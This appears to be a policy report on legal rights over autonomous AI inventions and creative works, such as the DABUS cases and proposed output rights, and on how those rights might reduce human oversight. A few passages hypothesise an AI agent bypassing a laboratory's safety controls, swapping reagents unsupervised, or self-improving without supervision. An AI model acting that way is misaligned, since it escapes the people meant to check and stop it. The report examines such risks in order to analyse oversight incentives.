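# Legal Rewards for Autonomous AI Output and Their Effect on Safety Incentives

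## What the law protects today, and what autonomy and safety incentives mean

Patents and copyright are exclusive rights that states grant over inventions and creative works. Most countries grant them only for work with a human inventor or author, a requirement this report calls the human-contribution rule. AI systems now produce "autonomous output", meaning inventions, texts and images with little or no human contribution to the content. Some scholars, litigants and companies want the law to protect this output too, through an "output right", which could be a patent, copyright or a new kind of right. Such a right could affect safety because a company that can own what its AI system produces by itself has one less reason to keep people in the process, and those people may be the ones who would notice when something goes wrong.

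### Patents, copyright and trade secrets

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using, selling or importing an invention, generally for 20 years from the application date. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, lists the main conditions for getting one in its *Frequently Asked Questions* on patents. The invention must be new, not obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field, and usable in industry. The applicant must also describe it well enough for such a person to reproduce it. The patent office publishes the description, and once the patent expires anyone may use the invention.

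States grant patents chiefly because inventions tend to cost much more to develop than to copy. A rival that copies a new drug has no research costs to recover and can undercut the firm that found it, so without protection fewer firms would fund the research. In return, inventors must explain methods they might otherwise have kept secret, and others can build on them or look for a way around them. Patents also help inventions reach the market. An inventor without a factory can license the patent to someone who has one, and can show the invention to a possible partner with less fear that the partner will "run away with the invention", as WIPO puts it.

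Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. A chemist who publishes an article about a molecule can stop others from reprinting the article, but her copyright doesn't stop them from making the molecule. Copyright applies as soon as the work exists, without an application, and in the United States it usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. The economic reasoning is similar to that for patents, since a novel or a film also costs far more to make than to copy.

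A firm can also protect information by keeping it secret. WIPO's *Frequently Asked Questions* on trade secrets give the usual conditions for legal protection: the information has commercial value because it is secret, only a limited group knows it, and its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, such as using confidentiality agreements. A trade secret needs no registration and has no expiry date, although it gives less protection than a patent. It protects against theft and breach of confidence, but not against a competitor who learns how the product works by taking it apart, or who finds the same thing independently and may even patent it. Pooley, then a deputy director general of WIPO, observed in *Trade Secrets* (2013) that businesses nevertheless rely on secrecy more than on any other form of protection.

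None of these conditions requires a human originator. A company whose AI system finds a better manufacturing process on its own can keep the process secret and profit from it today. Keeping a drug secret is much harder, because competitors can buy the pill and analyse it. The human-contribution rule therefore matters most for inventions that a company cannot sell without revealing them.

### Who can be an inventor

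Much of the case law on AI and inventorship stems from the computer scientist Stephen Thaler, who built an AI system called DABUS that he says invents things without him. A summary by the law firm Jones Day, *Federal Circuit Affirms Patent Inventors Must Be Human, Not AI* (2022), describes two of its products, a light beacon that flashes in a new way to attract attention and a drinks container based on fractal geometry. Thaler's group filed patent applications around the world naming DABUS as the sole inventor. According to Foley & Lardner (2022), another law firm, the filings were part of a campaign of several years to have patent law recognise AI inventors.

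In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court that hears patent cases, held that an inventor must be a natural person. It relied on the wording of the Patent Act, which defines an inventor as an "individual", uses "himself" and "herself" but never "itself", and requires inventors to swear that they believe the invention to be theirs. Thaler also argued that patents on AI-generated inventions would encourage innovation and disclosure, but the judges called this speculative. The US Patent and Trademark Office had not disputed his statement that he contributed nothing to the ideas, so the case never tested how independent his AI system, DABUS, was. The court also left open whether people who invent with AI's help can get patents. Patent law in the European Union and India also requires human inventors, as Singh, Sareen and Joshi explain in *Mapping the global borderlines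 of AI-assisted inventions* (2026). South Africa, however, has granted patents with DABUS as the inventor.

In February 2024, the USPTO issued guidance on AI-assisted inventions that borrowed a three-part test from *Pannu v. Iolab* (1998), a case about joint inventors. According to the law firm Carlton Fields, applicants had to show, among other things, that the human inventor contributed significantly to the invention's conception. The USPTO withdrew the guidance in full in November 2025. Its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) explains that the *Pannu* test determines which of several people count as joint inventors. Because an AI system is not a person, no question of joint inventorship arises when someone works alone with AI.

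Conception remains the test, as it is for every invention. A person conceives an invention when she forms a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working thing. A general goal or a research plan is not enough. Her idea must cover every element of the patent claim clearly enough that someone of ordinary skill could build the invention without extensive research or experiment. AI systems count as instruments, like laboratory equipment or research databases, even when they "generate ideas".

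Taken literally, this test is demanding. A chemist who asks an AI system for a molecule that blocks a certain protein has a goal, and the system supplies the molecule. She has a definite idea of the molecule once she has read the output, but the guidance does not make clear whether an idea acquired this way counts as her own conception. Law-firm commentary on Mondaq takes the generous view that the 2025 threshold is lower than the old one, and that recognising and pursuing a valuable AI output may now be enough.

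The USPTO will seldom find out whether the people named on a patent application are the true inventors, because it presumes that they are. As the patent firm Renner Otto reads the agency's guidance in *Again, the USPTO Comes Out with New Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventions*, the agency makes no inquiry unless the applicant names an AI system. An application can therefore get through the patent office with a nominal human, meaning a person who satisfies the inventorship requirement on paper but contributes or checks little. Litigation is riskier for the patent owner. The guidance does not bind courts, and judges have yet to rule on its approach, according to 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on an alert by the law firm Nixon Peabody. The firm also warns, based on its reading of *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*, that one claim without a human inventor could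 invalidate a whole patent, including the claims that people did conceive.

### Who can be an author

Thaler brought a parallel case in copyright. He applied to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture that his system, the Creativity Machine, had made on its own. He named the machine as author and himself as owner. The U.S. Copyright Office refused, and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). The Copyright Act does not define "author", so the judges looked at what its provisions imply about authors. Authors die, and copyright lasts for 70 years after their death. They leave widows, widowers and children who inherit rights, and they sign documents and form intentions. The court said that none of these traits is required for authorship, but that together they describe human beings.

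On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The ruling he appealed stands, though the justices could still take up the question in another case (Morgan Lewis, *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted*, 2026).

Thaler had warned that the rule would discourage the people who build and run creative AI. The D.C. Circuit answered that machines do not respond to economic incentives, and that people like Thaler still have reason to make works with AI's help and to claim rights in them. On that reasoning, copyright remains available to anyone who stays involved, since the author can be "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence". The judges did not decide whether Thaler himself qualified in that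 way, because he had failed to raise the point before the Copyright Office.

How much human involvement copyright requires is still disputed. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded that copyright protects AI output only where a human author has determined sufficient expressive elements (*Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, 2025). With present technology, prompts alone do not give a user that much control, according to the report as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025). Jason Allen, an artist who won a state fair's digital art competition in 2022 with a picture he made using the image generator Midjourney, is challenging this position in a federal court in Colorado. His case was still open in July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026). In a brief for the U.S. Copyright Office (2026), government lawyers argue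 that the image Midjourney generated is not copyrightable.

The human-author rule probably matters more in practice than Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* commentary predicts. The commentary expects the rule to have little effect because applicants can name the AI's user as the author, but the Copyright Office refused to protect the AI-generated images in the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* even though the application named a human author. However, an examiner can refuse AI-generated material only if she knows about it, and a finished picture may show little of how it was made. A few countries, including the United Kingdom, avoid the problem by protecting computer-generated works that have no human author.

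### Degrees of autonomy

In both of Thaler's cases, the machine supposedly did all the work. In most real work, such as the search for a molecule to treat a cancer, people and machines both contribute. PYMNTS's *Patent Offices Race to Define Who Owns Agentic AI Inventions* (2026) reports that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own with software and other tools, are already active in drug discovery.

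At the human-led end, a chemist designs the molecule herself and uses software only to predict how well it will bind to a protein in the tumour. When the system has a little more autonomy, she specifies the protein and the chemical family, the system proposes two hundred structures, and she picks one and alters it. When it has more still, she specifies only the protein. The system designs candidates, sends them to a robotic laboratory, and uses the results to design the next batch, but she approves each batch before the robots start. At the most autonomous end, the company gives the system a standing instruction to find new treatments. The system chooses the disease, the protein and the molecule, runs the experiments and drafts the patent application, and a person first learns of the molecule from that draft.

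Nobody can say exactly where along this path human conception stops. According to 商傳媒, Nixon Peabody advises looking at the prompt. A researcher who gives an AI system the genetic data of particular cancer patients and tells it to find genes that meet stated conditions can argue that the system merely carried out her instructions. A researcher who asks for every possible therapy in the data would need to show that she did creative screening or testing of her own afterwards.

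From the chemist to the standing instruction, the system's contribution to the idea changes along with how much it may do without asking, but the two can also vary independently. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish a model's output from an agent's decision and from its action. They describe an agent's authority by the data it may read, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. A system that devises a molecule by itself has almost no authority if it only displays the structure on a screen. Another system might run a chemist's own recipe on laboratory equipment, where it could start a fire, without having contributed anything to the idea.

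### Contribution and oversight

The law determines inventorship and authorship by who contributed the idea or the expression. Safety depends on human oversight, which means a person can actually check, correct or stop the system.

Suppose a chemist works out the full structure of a molecule and how to make it, then leaves an AI agent running a robotic laboratory over the weekend, unsupervised and with no way to stop it from outside. Her patent is as sound as any because she conceived the molecule, but nobody will notice if the agent swaps one reagent for another and produces a toxic gas. Now suppose an AI system devises the molecules, and a safety board examines each one before synthesis, rejects those it distrusts and can shut the laboratory down. Oversight is strong, but on a strict reading of conception the molecule has no inventor, because nobody on the board had the idea. DABUS fits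 this second pattern if Thaler's account is right. He disclaimed any part in the ideas, but he owned and maintained the machine and could presumably have switched it off.

Contribution and oversight overlap when a person's review is itself inventive. If creative selection among AI outputs can make someone an inventor, as the commentary on Mondaq suggests, the human-contribution rule gives companies a reason to have a person review those outputs. But that review may not cover safety. A chemist looking for the most promising molecule in a list of two hundred may not consider which ones would be dangerous to make, or what the agent did to the laboratory's equipment while producing the list.

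### Safety incentives and the causal claim

A safety incentive is a private gain or loss that leads a developer or user to spend more or less on oversight and other safeguards. For example, a drug company might employ a chemist to review its system's work. The company gains when she prevents failed trials and lawsuits. Under the human-contribution rule, it may also gain a patent if her contribution makes the molecule patentable. Its losses are her salary and the hours the system spends waiting for her. An output right would remove the patent as a reason to employ her, because the company could own the molecule whether or not she took part.

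The claim is therefore that an output right would lead developers to involve people less than they otherwise would, and that less human involvement makes AI systems riskier. Either part could be wrong. Developers already have strong reasons to automate because it saves money and time, so an output right matters only as far as it adds to those reasons. If a nominal human inventor is enough to secure a patent today, the current rule keeps few people doing real work, and an output right would change little. The effect on risk depends on what the people removed were doing. A company loses no safety by removing a chemist who only signed the inventor's declaration, and it may gain some by replacing a tired reviewer with a better automated check.

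Both links must also involve the same people. The rule may keep a chemist in the process for her ideas, but no patent depends on the technician who watches the robots, so he may lose his job anyway. An output right would then reduce human involvement but leave the risk roughly unchanged.

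## Proposals to protect output made with little human input

A legal right to AI output can lead a company to remove people from research or creative work only if the company can get the right without them. Some proposals would allow this by giving a company rights to whatever its AI system produces, while others would protect the output only if a person had directed the system or checked its work.

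### Patents and copyright for the system's owner

Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey, led the team that filed the DABUS patent applications. In a letter, Abbott (2019) asked the USPTO to name an AI system as the inventor whenever it had done work that would make a person an inventor, and to grant the patent to the system's owner unless the parties agreed otherwise by contract. He wanted ordinary patents, which would last the usual 20 years. As a fallback, he suggested that the law treat the owner, user or programmer as the inventor, even if that person did not meet the normal test. The Federal Circuit has since ruled that inventors must be human, so either version would now need a new statute.

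Abbott wants the machine named out of concern for human inventors, not for machine rights. In an article for WIPO's magazine, Abbott (2019) objected that someone who merely asks an AI system to solve a problem would otherwise get the same credit as someone who really invents. In the letter, Abbott also points out that before 1952, US courts could refuse a patent if the idea had come from long experiment and not from a "flash of genius". Congress abolished that test, and Abbott concludes that patentability should depend on the invention, not on how it came about.

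For copyright he proposed a simpler rule. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025), he suggested that the law presume that an AI system's owner is the author of whatever the system generates. His rule would presumably borrow the fixed term that US law already sets for works that employees make for a company. In *Disrupting Creativity* (2023), Abbott and Rothman prefer to call the AI system itself the author and let a legal surrogate hold the rights, according to Elmahjub's summary in *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (2025).

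Abbott expects these rights to influence the people who build, own and use AI systems. A system is worth more if its owner can patent what it invents, so developers will invest more in it. He also objects that, under the present rule, a company that could invent more efficiently with AI "has to rely on human researchers to obtain patent protection". People who worry about safety fear that output rights would end that reliance, an outcome Abbott considers a benefit.

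### A separate right with a shorter term

Legislators could instead create a sui generis right, which is a statutory right for one kind of subject matter, separate from patents and copyright. The United States did so for semiconductor chip designs in 1984. Several commenters proposed such a right for AI output to the U.S. Copyright Office, though only in outline. Seth Polansky wanted a shorter term for AI-generated material and a clearer rule about who owns it. The company ImageRights wanted the right to reflect the balance between human input and AI processing. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, saw a possible benefit in cheaper and faster registration. The Office's summary of these comments does not specify how many years protection would last.

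A shorter term of protection makes sense if AI systems invent cheaply, because the owner has less investment to recover. In *AI-Generated Inventions*, de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman accept this in theory but reject a separate right in practice. Officials would have to decide which inventions came from an AI system, and applicants would describe theirs in whatever way earned the stronger right. Applicants similarly reworded business-method applications to avoid a second review that the USPTO introduced in 2000. Interest groups would also lobby over any special category. The TRIPS Agreement, a trade treaty on intellectual property, requires patents to last at least 20 years, although a right that isn't a patent might avoid that requirement.

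The same scholars want the law to be neutral between people and machines. They think a company developing a vaccine should choose between assigning pharmacologists and investing in an AI system based on efficiency, not on which legal right it will get. The present rule isn't neutral, because the pharmacologists' vaccine is safer to patent. A full output right would remove that advantage, while a right lasting, say, five years would preserve much of it, since the company would still gain 15 more years of exclusivity by having people invent the vaccine. But it could also gain those years by naming a nominal human inventor on the application, the kind of relabelling that de Rassenfosse and his co-authors predict.

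One proposal is an optional scheme for certifying AI systems that invent. A company could submit its system to the patent office, and examiners would check whether it reliably produces new and non-obvious inventions. If it did, its later inventions would get patents without individual examination, apart from random checks and a fresh review after any major change to the system. In return, the company might accept a shorter patent term or a duty to license the patents on fair terms. It could still use the slower standard route for its best inventions. The certificate would cover the quality of the inventions but not the safety of the system that made them. Examiners would also no longer read every application, which would reduce human involvement in examination as well as in inventing.

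### Rights for the people who direct the system

In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind describe markets they want to build, in which AI agents and people trade research ideas, data and laboratory time. One option they raise would still require a human inventor but would widen the legal definition of conception to cover people who define the problem, set constraints, give feedback and steer the agents. A chemist who did this could get an ordinary patent on a molecule that an agent devised. The researchers hope that such protection would persuade private investors to pay for laboratory tests. They also mention a new legal framework tailored to AI research, but they don't say how long its protection would last or choose between the two options.

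Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, are more concerned with proof. An AI agent's behaviour is partly random, changes as the user works with it, and adapts to new situations. After weeks of exchanges, neither the chemist nor a court may be able to tell which parts of the final molecule were her idea. Mukherjee and Chang therefore propose that if reasonable record-keeping can't separate the human and AI contributions, the law should treat them as equal and give the rights to the person who directed the work. They call this "functional equivalence".

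In copyright, this would be a presumption that a human is the author. The applicant would name the person who initiated and directed the work, keep records such as prompts and edits, and certify that a person had reviewed and approved the final version. A challenger could defeat the presumption with clear evidence that the system had worked purely on its own. The change to patent law would need legislation. The inventors would be the people who directed the discovery, verified the result and put the invention into practice, and they would have to tell the patent office about any material contribution by AI. The usual terms would presumably apply, since these would be ordinary patents and copyrights.

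In the earlier example, a drug company gives its system a standing instruction to find new treatments and first learns of a molecule from the draft patent application. Abbott's rule would give the company a full patent, and a sui generis right would give it shorter protection. The company would have a weak claim under the DeepMind researchers' wider idea of conception, because nobody defined this problem or steered the work. Mukherjee and Chang would probably reject the claim. But if a chemist had named the protein and approved each batch of candidates, she could be the inventor under either of these last two approaches.

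Abbott's rule and the sui generis right would reward a company for full autonomy, while the proposals based on human direction would reward it for keeping just enough human direction to qualify. How much this difference matters depends on whether the directing person does any real work, since a company would spend much less on having someone sign a certificate of final review than on having them do the review.

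### Whether developers need the incentive

Both sides of this debate accept that patents don't motivate machines. Google told the U.S. Copyright Office that AI systems "do not need an incentive to create", and Abbott agrees. The two sides disagree about whether people would build fewer inventive systems if they couldn't own the output.

Gabison's *Who Holds the Right to Exclude for Machine Work Products?* sets out an argument for protecting such output, based on *Bowman v. Monsanto* (2013). In that case, the US Supreme Court ruled against a farmer who had grown new crops of Monsanto's patented soybeans from grain bought at a local elevator. If buyers could freely reproduce the seed, the patent would lose most of its value after the first sale. Similarly, without protection for its output, the developer of an inventive AI system might have to charge its first customers for everything the system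 would ever invent, which few could afford.

Gabison nevertheless concludes that AI output should belong to the public. The system's creator, owner and operator may be different parties, and giving one of them a right weakens the others' incentives. A drug company, for example, would pay little for a system whose developer kept the rights to every molecule. He expects the parties to earn their money through contracts and other business models. But if the parties can bargain well enough to do without a right, they can probably also bargain over who should hold one, as Abbott's proposal allows.

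De Rassenfosse and colleagues assume for simplicity that an AI system invents at no cost. The inventions then need no reward, but someone must still pay to build the system. A patent on the system itself might be enough to justify that expense, and patents on every invention it produced could pay the developer far more than necessary. They conclude that the incentive to invent does not alone settle whether the law should grant patents on the inventions.

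An output right could also lose value as AI spreads. Abbott (2016) suggested that computers could one day replace the person of ordinary skill whom patent law uses to judge whether an invention is obvious. Many inventions that seem clever today would then be too obvious to patent. The higher bar would apply to human inventors too, so a company could lose patents whether AI or people made its inventions.

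The U.S. Copyright Office found it "not clear that new incentives are needed". AI had developed and spread quickly without any general right in its output. Developers could already rely on investment, an early lead over competitors, and legal protection for their software and machinery. Hugging Face, an AI company, told the Office that the prospect of copyright in model output drives "very little to no innovation" in the field. About half of the comments dealt with copyrightability, and in the vast majority of those, the commenters considered existing law adequate.

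That is reasonable evidence about chatbots and image generators, but weaker evidence about drug discovery, because the commenters were discussing copyright and making a picture costs almost nothing. Xiyin Tang and her co-signatories pointed out to the Office that someone who produces works that cheaply can compete with copiers even without legal protection. A company deciding whether to build a robotic laboratory faces much higher costs.

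With so little evidence, the conclusion depends largely on who has the burden of proof. Elmahjub places it on those who want copyright for raw AI output, because he regards the public domain as the default and every exclusive right as an exception that needs justification. Abbott starts from the opposite presumption, that the law should treat people and AI systems alike when they do the same work.

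How serious the safety worry is also depends on whether output rights would increase investment. If Abbott is right that they would draw much more money into inventive AI, they would also speed up the move towards autonomy. If Hugging Face's account holds beyond generative media, the rights would achieve little, but they would also do little harm to safety.

However, a right could change how companies use AI systems even if it did not affect how many they built. The U.S. Copyright Office shared commenters' concern that AI content could displace human authors, and thought that legal protection might make matters worse. Universal Music Group had told the Office that an estimated 170 million AI-generated tracks were already threatening to dilute musicians' royalties, and the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, had warned that incentives for AI content could "obliterate the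 markets for much human creation". Like Abbott, these critics expect an output right to reduce the number of people at work, but the harm they have in mind is cultural and economic.

### Paying for tests and development

A better argument for patents is that they encourage companies to develop an invention after it has been made. An AI system might propose a cancer drug in an afternoon, but a company must still put it through clinical trials. Tomašev and colleagues cite an estimate of $2.6 billion for bringing a new drug to market and note that inflation-adjusted development costs roughly double every nine years. If rivals could copy the drug as soon as the trials showed it worked, few companies would pay for the trials.

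De Rassenfosse and colleagues support this argument with the history of inventions owned by the US government. Before 1980, the government generally kept the patents and refused to license them exclusively. Companies had licensed fewer than 5% of the 28,000 patents that federal agencies held, compared with 25–30% of the patents that the government had let companies keep. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 then allowed universities to patent federally funded inventions and license them exclusively, and their patenting and licensing income rose. The gap between the two licensing rates probably exaggerates the effect of ownership, because companies would mostly have kept the inventions they expected to sell. Still, it fits the argument that firms hesitate to develop something their competitors can use for free.

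Patents also make it safer to offer an invention to a company that can develop it, which would help an AI developer with no experience of running trials. Research by Hegde and Luo, which de Rassenfosse and colleagues cite, found that companies reached licensing deals sooner once the USPTO began publishing applications 18 months after filing. A drug company that runs its own AI system needs less of this help. But if AI inventions were patentable, owners of inventive systems could amass huge portfolios, and a competitor might need licences to hundreds of overlapping patents before it could sell a product. Weighing these effects, de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman make only an "uneasy case" for granting patents on AI inventions.

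Yet the argument doesn't depend on who or what made the invention. They imagine a world in which everyone already knows every useful chemical compound. Nobody could invent a drug, but companies would still need an exclusive right before they would pay to test a compound, and the government could auction that right. A reward for testing would give the company its return on the trials whether a chemist or a machine had found the molecule. This reward would not depend on autonomy either, so it would also remove the advantage that human inventors have today. Unlike an output right, it would pay nothing for untested molecules.

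In medicine, the costs that patents help recover include safety testing. An output right could therefore pay for one kind of checking even as it reduced the need for human inventors. This checking would come late and cover only the product. A clinical trial can reveal that a drug damages the liver, but not that an AI agent bypassed a laboratory's safety controls while making it.

The argument gives little support to copyright in autonomous output, since a picture needs no trials. The closest argument in the copyright debate is about uncertainty. Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub, which hosts software code, told the U.S. Copyright Office that without assurance of protection the "commercial viability of the works made using AI tools is undermined", and that fewer people would adopt the tools. But their comment concerns works that people make with AI tools, and the Office replied that authors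 don't lose copyright by using AI as an aid. A firm rule that autonomous output is in the public domain would also remove the uncertainty just as well as a rule protecting that output.

### Avoiding secrecy

Tomašev and colleagues fear that well-funded companies would keep AI discoveries secret if they couldn't patent them, which would make science more opaque rather than add to public knowledge. Abbott likewise expects patents to encourage disclosure.

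An output right would probably increase disclosure less than it might seem, because companies already prefer to keep many patentable inventions secret and could still do so. The right would increase disclosure mainly for inventions that a company could hide but would rather patent, such as a manufacturing process that a rival might soon discover for itself. De Rassenfosse and colleagues see no reason why companies should choose between secrecy and patenting differently for AI inventions. They also note that people still dispute how much useful information patents reveal.

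A patent on a molecule need not disclose details that matter for safety, such as how much the AI system did alone, what went wrong or who supervised it. Mukherjee and Chang would require applicants to disclose AI's role, which would help outsiders see where companies use autonomous systems, but not how well they supervise them.

The human-contribution rule gives companies a reason to hide what their AI systems did. Abbott reports that people have claimed since the 1980s to hold patents on AI-generated inventions, but that none had disclosed the AI system's role in the application. Some of the earliest of these people say their lawyers told them to name themselves as the inventors. A full output right would remove this reason to hide the AI system's role, but a sui generis right with a shorter term would not, since an applicant who disclosed that role would lose years of protection.

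### What the proponents say about autonomy and safety

Abbott openly favours more inventive AI. The abstract of his 2016 article *I Think, Therefore I Invent*, as quoted in the blog post *Should computers be considered inventors under US Patent Law?* (2016), says that recognising computers as inventors would encourage "the development of creative computers". It also lists the displacement of human inventors among the resulting challenges. His article for WIPO's magazine argues that treating people and AI alike in law will tend to improve human well-being, but doesn't discuss safety or oversight.

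Tomašev and colleagues at DeepMind also want autonomous science to grow, but they discuss its dangers in much more detail. They describe AI agents that could help design pathogens and others that could improve themselves without supervision. They warn that faster research will need more human experts to review it, and that reviewers may trust the machines too readily. But they treat these problems separately from intellectual property, and don't ask whether the protection they consider would encourage more autonomous research than those experts could check.

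Opponents of these proposals don't address safety either. When the U.S. Copyright Office weighed the arguments for changing the law, it considered incentives, creators with disabilities, international competition and legal clarity, but not whether an output right would make AI systems more or less safe to run.

Mukherjee and Chang come closest to connecting legal rewards with safety. They oppose a sui generis right partly because it would separate ownership from responsibility, leaving it unclear who must warn the public about a dangerous product or recall it. They would combine their ownership rule with stricter liability for companies that develop and deploy AI in high-risk fields. Without that liability, their patent rule would give a chemist a reason to confirm that a molecule works as claimed, but not to check whether it was safe to make.

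## Economic theory: how the reward changes a developer's choice

An output right can remove people from research only if the present rule is what keeps them there. This report uses its own simple model to illustrate when that is so, which quantities matter, and how large they need to be. The model's numbers are made up, so it can't prove anything about real companies.

### A company chooses between two routes

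Suppose a drug company wants a new molecule. On the human-led route, its chemists design the molecule using software. On the autonomous route, an AI system does the work and nobody contributes to the idea. The molecule is worth Vp to the company with exclusive rights and V0 if rivals can copy it. Each route has a production cost, c, and an expected cost of harm, L, which for now includes only harm the company pays for itself, such as a wrecked laboratory or a lost lawsuit.

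Under the human-contribution rule, the human-led route earns Vp − c − L. On the autonomous route, the company can go without a patent and receive V0, or pay k for a nominal human and receive Vp − k. It will choose the more profitable option, so the rule reduces its return on this route by min(Vp − V0, k) and favours human-led work by the same amount. An output right removes this advantage because the company then receives Vp on both routes, which differ only in costs and harm.

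Suppose that Vp is 100 and V0 is 70, in millions of dollars. The human-led route costs 40 to run, and the company expects to pay 2 for harm. The autonomous route costs 20 to run, and the company expects to pay 8 for harm. Suppose also that courts reliably strike down patents with nominal inventors, so that k is too high to be worth paying. The human-led route then earns 58 and the autonomous route 42, so the company uses its chemists. With an output right, the autonomous route earns 72, so the company switches to it.

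| Situation | Human-led | Autonomous | Company chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-contribution rule, V0 = 70, no usable nominal human | 58 | 42 | Human-led |
| Output right | 58 | 72 | Autonomous |
| Human-contribution rule, V0 = 95 | 58 | 67 | Autonomous |
| Human-contribution rule, nominal human costs 1 | 58 | 71 | Autonomous |
| Output right, company pays for harm of 30 | 58 | 50 | Human-led |

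The autonomous route costs 14 less than using the chemists once harm is included (28 against 42). The rule keeps the chemists at work only if losing the patent and using a nominal human would each cost the company more than 14. If the molecule is worth 95 without a patent, or a nominal human costs 1, the company has already automated. An output right would then still raise its profit, without changing who does the work.

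V0 is high when a company can keep an invention secret or sell it before anyone copies it, and low for a pill that competitors can analyse. AI-made pictures may lose about a third of their value without copyright. *Generative AI and Copyright* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) cites a 2025 study by Li, Cheah and Kim, which found that prices for AI art projects on large freelancing platforms fell by roughly 32% after a US court held such art uncopyrightable. That is close to the drop from 100 to 70 in the example, though a freelancer's price only roughly measures what a work is worth to its owner.

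The cost of a nominal human, k, includes the risk that a court later cancels the patent. If the person costs 1 and the patent fails with probability q, then k is 1 + 30q, and the company prefers real chemists only if q exceeds 43%. How often companies take that risk is an empirical question. A weaker output right might also leave the chemists in place. If a five-year right made the molecule worth 80, the autonomous route would be worth only 52 to the company. The company would switch to that route only if the right made the molecule worth more than 86.

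### Harm that the company does not pay for

Now suppose that the autonomous route causes expected harm of 30. The company still pays 8, and neighbours, patients or taxpayers bear the other 22. Switching saves 20 in production costs but adds 28 in harm, so society loses 8 while the company gains 14. If the law charged the company for all the harm, its payoff from the autonomous route would fall to 50 and it would keep the chemists.

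Such a charge works even where the human-contribution rule fails. The autonomous route would earn 45 if the molecule were worth 95 without a patent, and 49 with a nominal human contributor, both below 58. Liability law can impose the charge only if courts can trace the harm to the company and the company can pay.

The human-contribution rule can also make society worse off. If the autonomous route really causes harm of only 8, it is better for society by 14, and a rule that keeps the company on the human-led route wastes that amount. The switch is harmful only if the true harm exceeds 22, and even that assumes the chemists make the work safer. If they only supply ideas, and nobody watches the robots on either route, both routes might cause harm of 30, and the switch would save 20 without making the work less safe.

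The company could instead hire a technician to watch the robots on the autonomous route. Suppose he costs 5 and halves the harm, from 30 to 15. Society would gain 10, but the company pays for only about a quarter of the harm, so it would save about 4, less than he costs, and wouldn't hire him. Neither legal rule changes this calculation, because hiring him doesn't affect whether the company gets a patent.

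An output right could even increase care when an accident would stop the company from selling the product. For example, a check might cost 4 and lower the chance of such an accident by five percentage points. If the molecule is worth 70 without the exclusive right and 100 with it, the check saves an expected 3.5 or 5 respectively, so the company buys it only if it has the right. This incentive helps with dangers such as a toxic drug that regulators would withdraw, but does little to prevent a chemical leak that injures neighbours while the drug stays on sale.

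### Fewer people per project, or more projects

In the main example, the company makes the same molecule with fewer people, which economists call a substitution effect. An output right could also draw more money into autonomous systems overall, which is called a scale effect.

Suppose a molecule for a rare disease is worth 35 with exclusivity and 15 without, and costs are the same as before. The human-led route would lose 7 and the autonomous route without a patent would lose 13, so nobody makes the molecule. With an output right, the autonomous route would instead earn 7. The right displaces no human chemists in this case, but it adds an autonomous project, and if the true harm is 30, other people bear 22 of it. Patients also gain a drug that would not otherwise exist. The project is worthwhile overall if their benefit, beyond what they pay, exceeds 15, which is the harm to others minus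 the developer's profit.

In the main example, by contrast, the autonomous route earns 42 without any right. If the company had no chemists to fall back on, it would still make the molecule, and the right would only add to its income. Elmahjub similarly objects that copyright for output that takes minimal human input would give more protection than the work needs.

Researchers could not separate the two effects just by counting autonomous inventions before and after a change in the law. They would also need to know how many people worked on each project and whether the company would have done the project without the change. Neither effect is large where adding a nominal human costs little. For example, when k is 1, the company already earns 6 from the rare-disease molecule and has no need to wait for a new law.

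### How much reaches the developer

The drug company that owns the molecule often buys its AI system from a separate developer. In the main example, an output right makes the autonomous route worth 14 more than the human-led one. A developer with no competitors could raise its price by almost that much before the drug company went back to its chemists. If several developers sold equally good systems, competition would hold the price near cost and the drug company would keep the gain. The drug company would remove its chemists in either case, though its incentive to do so would be strongest if the developer took none of the gain. The developer's share matters a great deal for the scale effect because it helps pay for the next, more autonomous system.

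So far, users seem to keep most of the value from AI. In *The economics of copyright and AI*, written for the European Parliament, Peukert (2025) cites an estimate that Americans gain about $97 billion a year from AI beyond what they pay for it, compared with industry revenues of $7 billion. He also expects any copyright royalties on training data to fall largely on end users, as happens when prices follow costs. Customers have since become more price-conscious, with companies increasingly sending work to cheaper models (Axios, *OpenAI's CFO pitches a new way to measure AI's value*, 2026). These observations concern AI in general, where many products are close substitutes. The developer of a system that was uniquely good at finding drugs could keep a much larger share of the value.

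Developers may also take a share of the invention instead of relying on the price of the service. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* predicts that licensing and "IP-based agreements" will "share in the value created" in fields including drug discovery. OpenAI researcher Kevin Weil later explained that this referred to interest from large organisations and that the company would not claim individual users' discoveries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*. A royalty on a patented molecule is worth little if the patent is invalid, so a developer with such a deal would benefit directly from an output right. It would receive the full benefit if it ran its own drug programme.

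### Why protection could slow AI development

More demand for autonomous systems does not necessarily lead to better ones, at least in creative fields. Yang and Zhang reach this result in a model of copyright first drafted in February 2024 and revised in December 2025. In *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, Liang and Lu (2026) say that economic theory on the subject remains limited and name this model as one of two early contributions. The other, by Gans, concerns payment for training data and doesn't examine protection for output.

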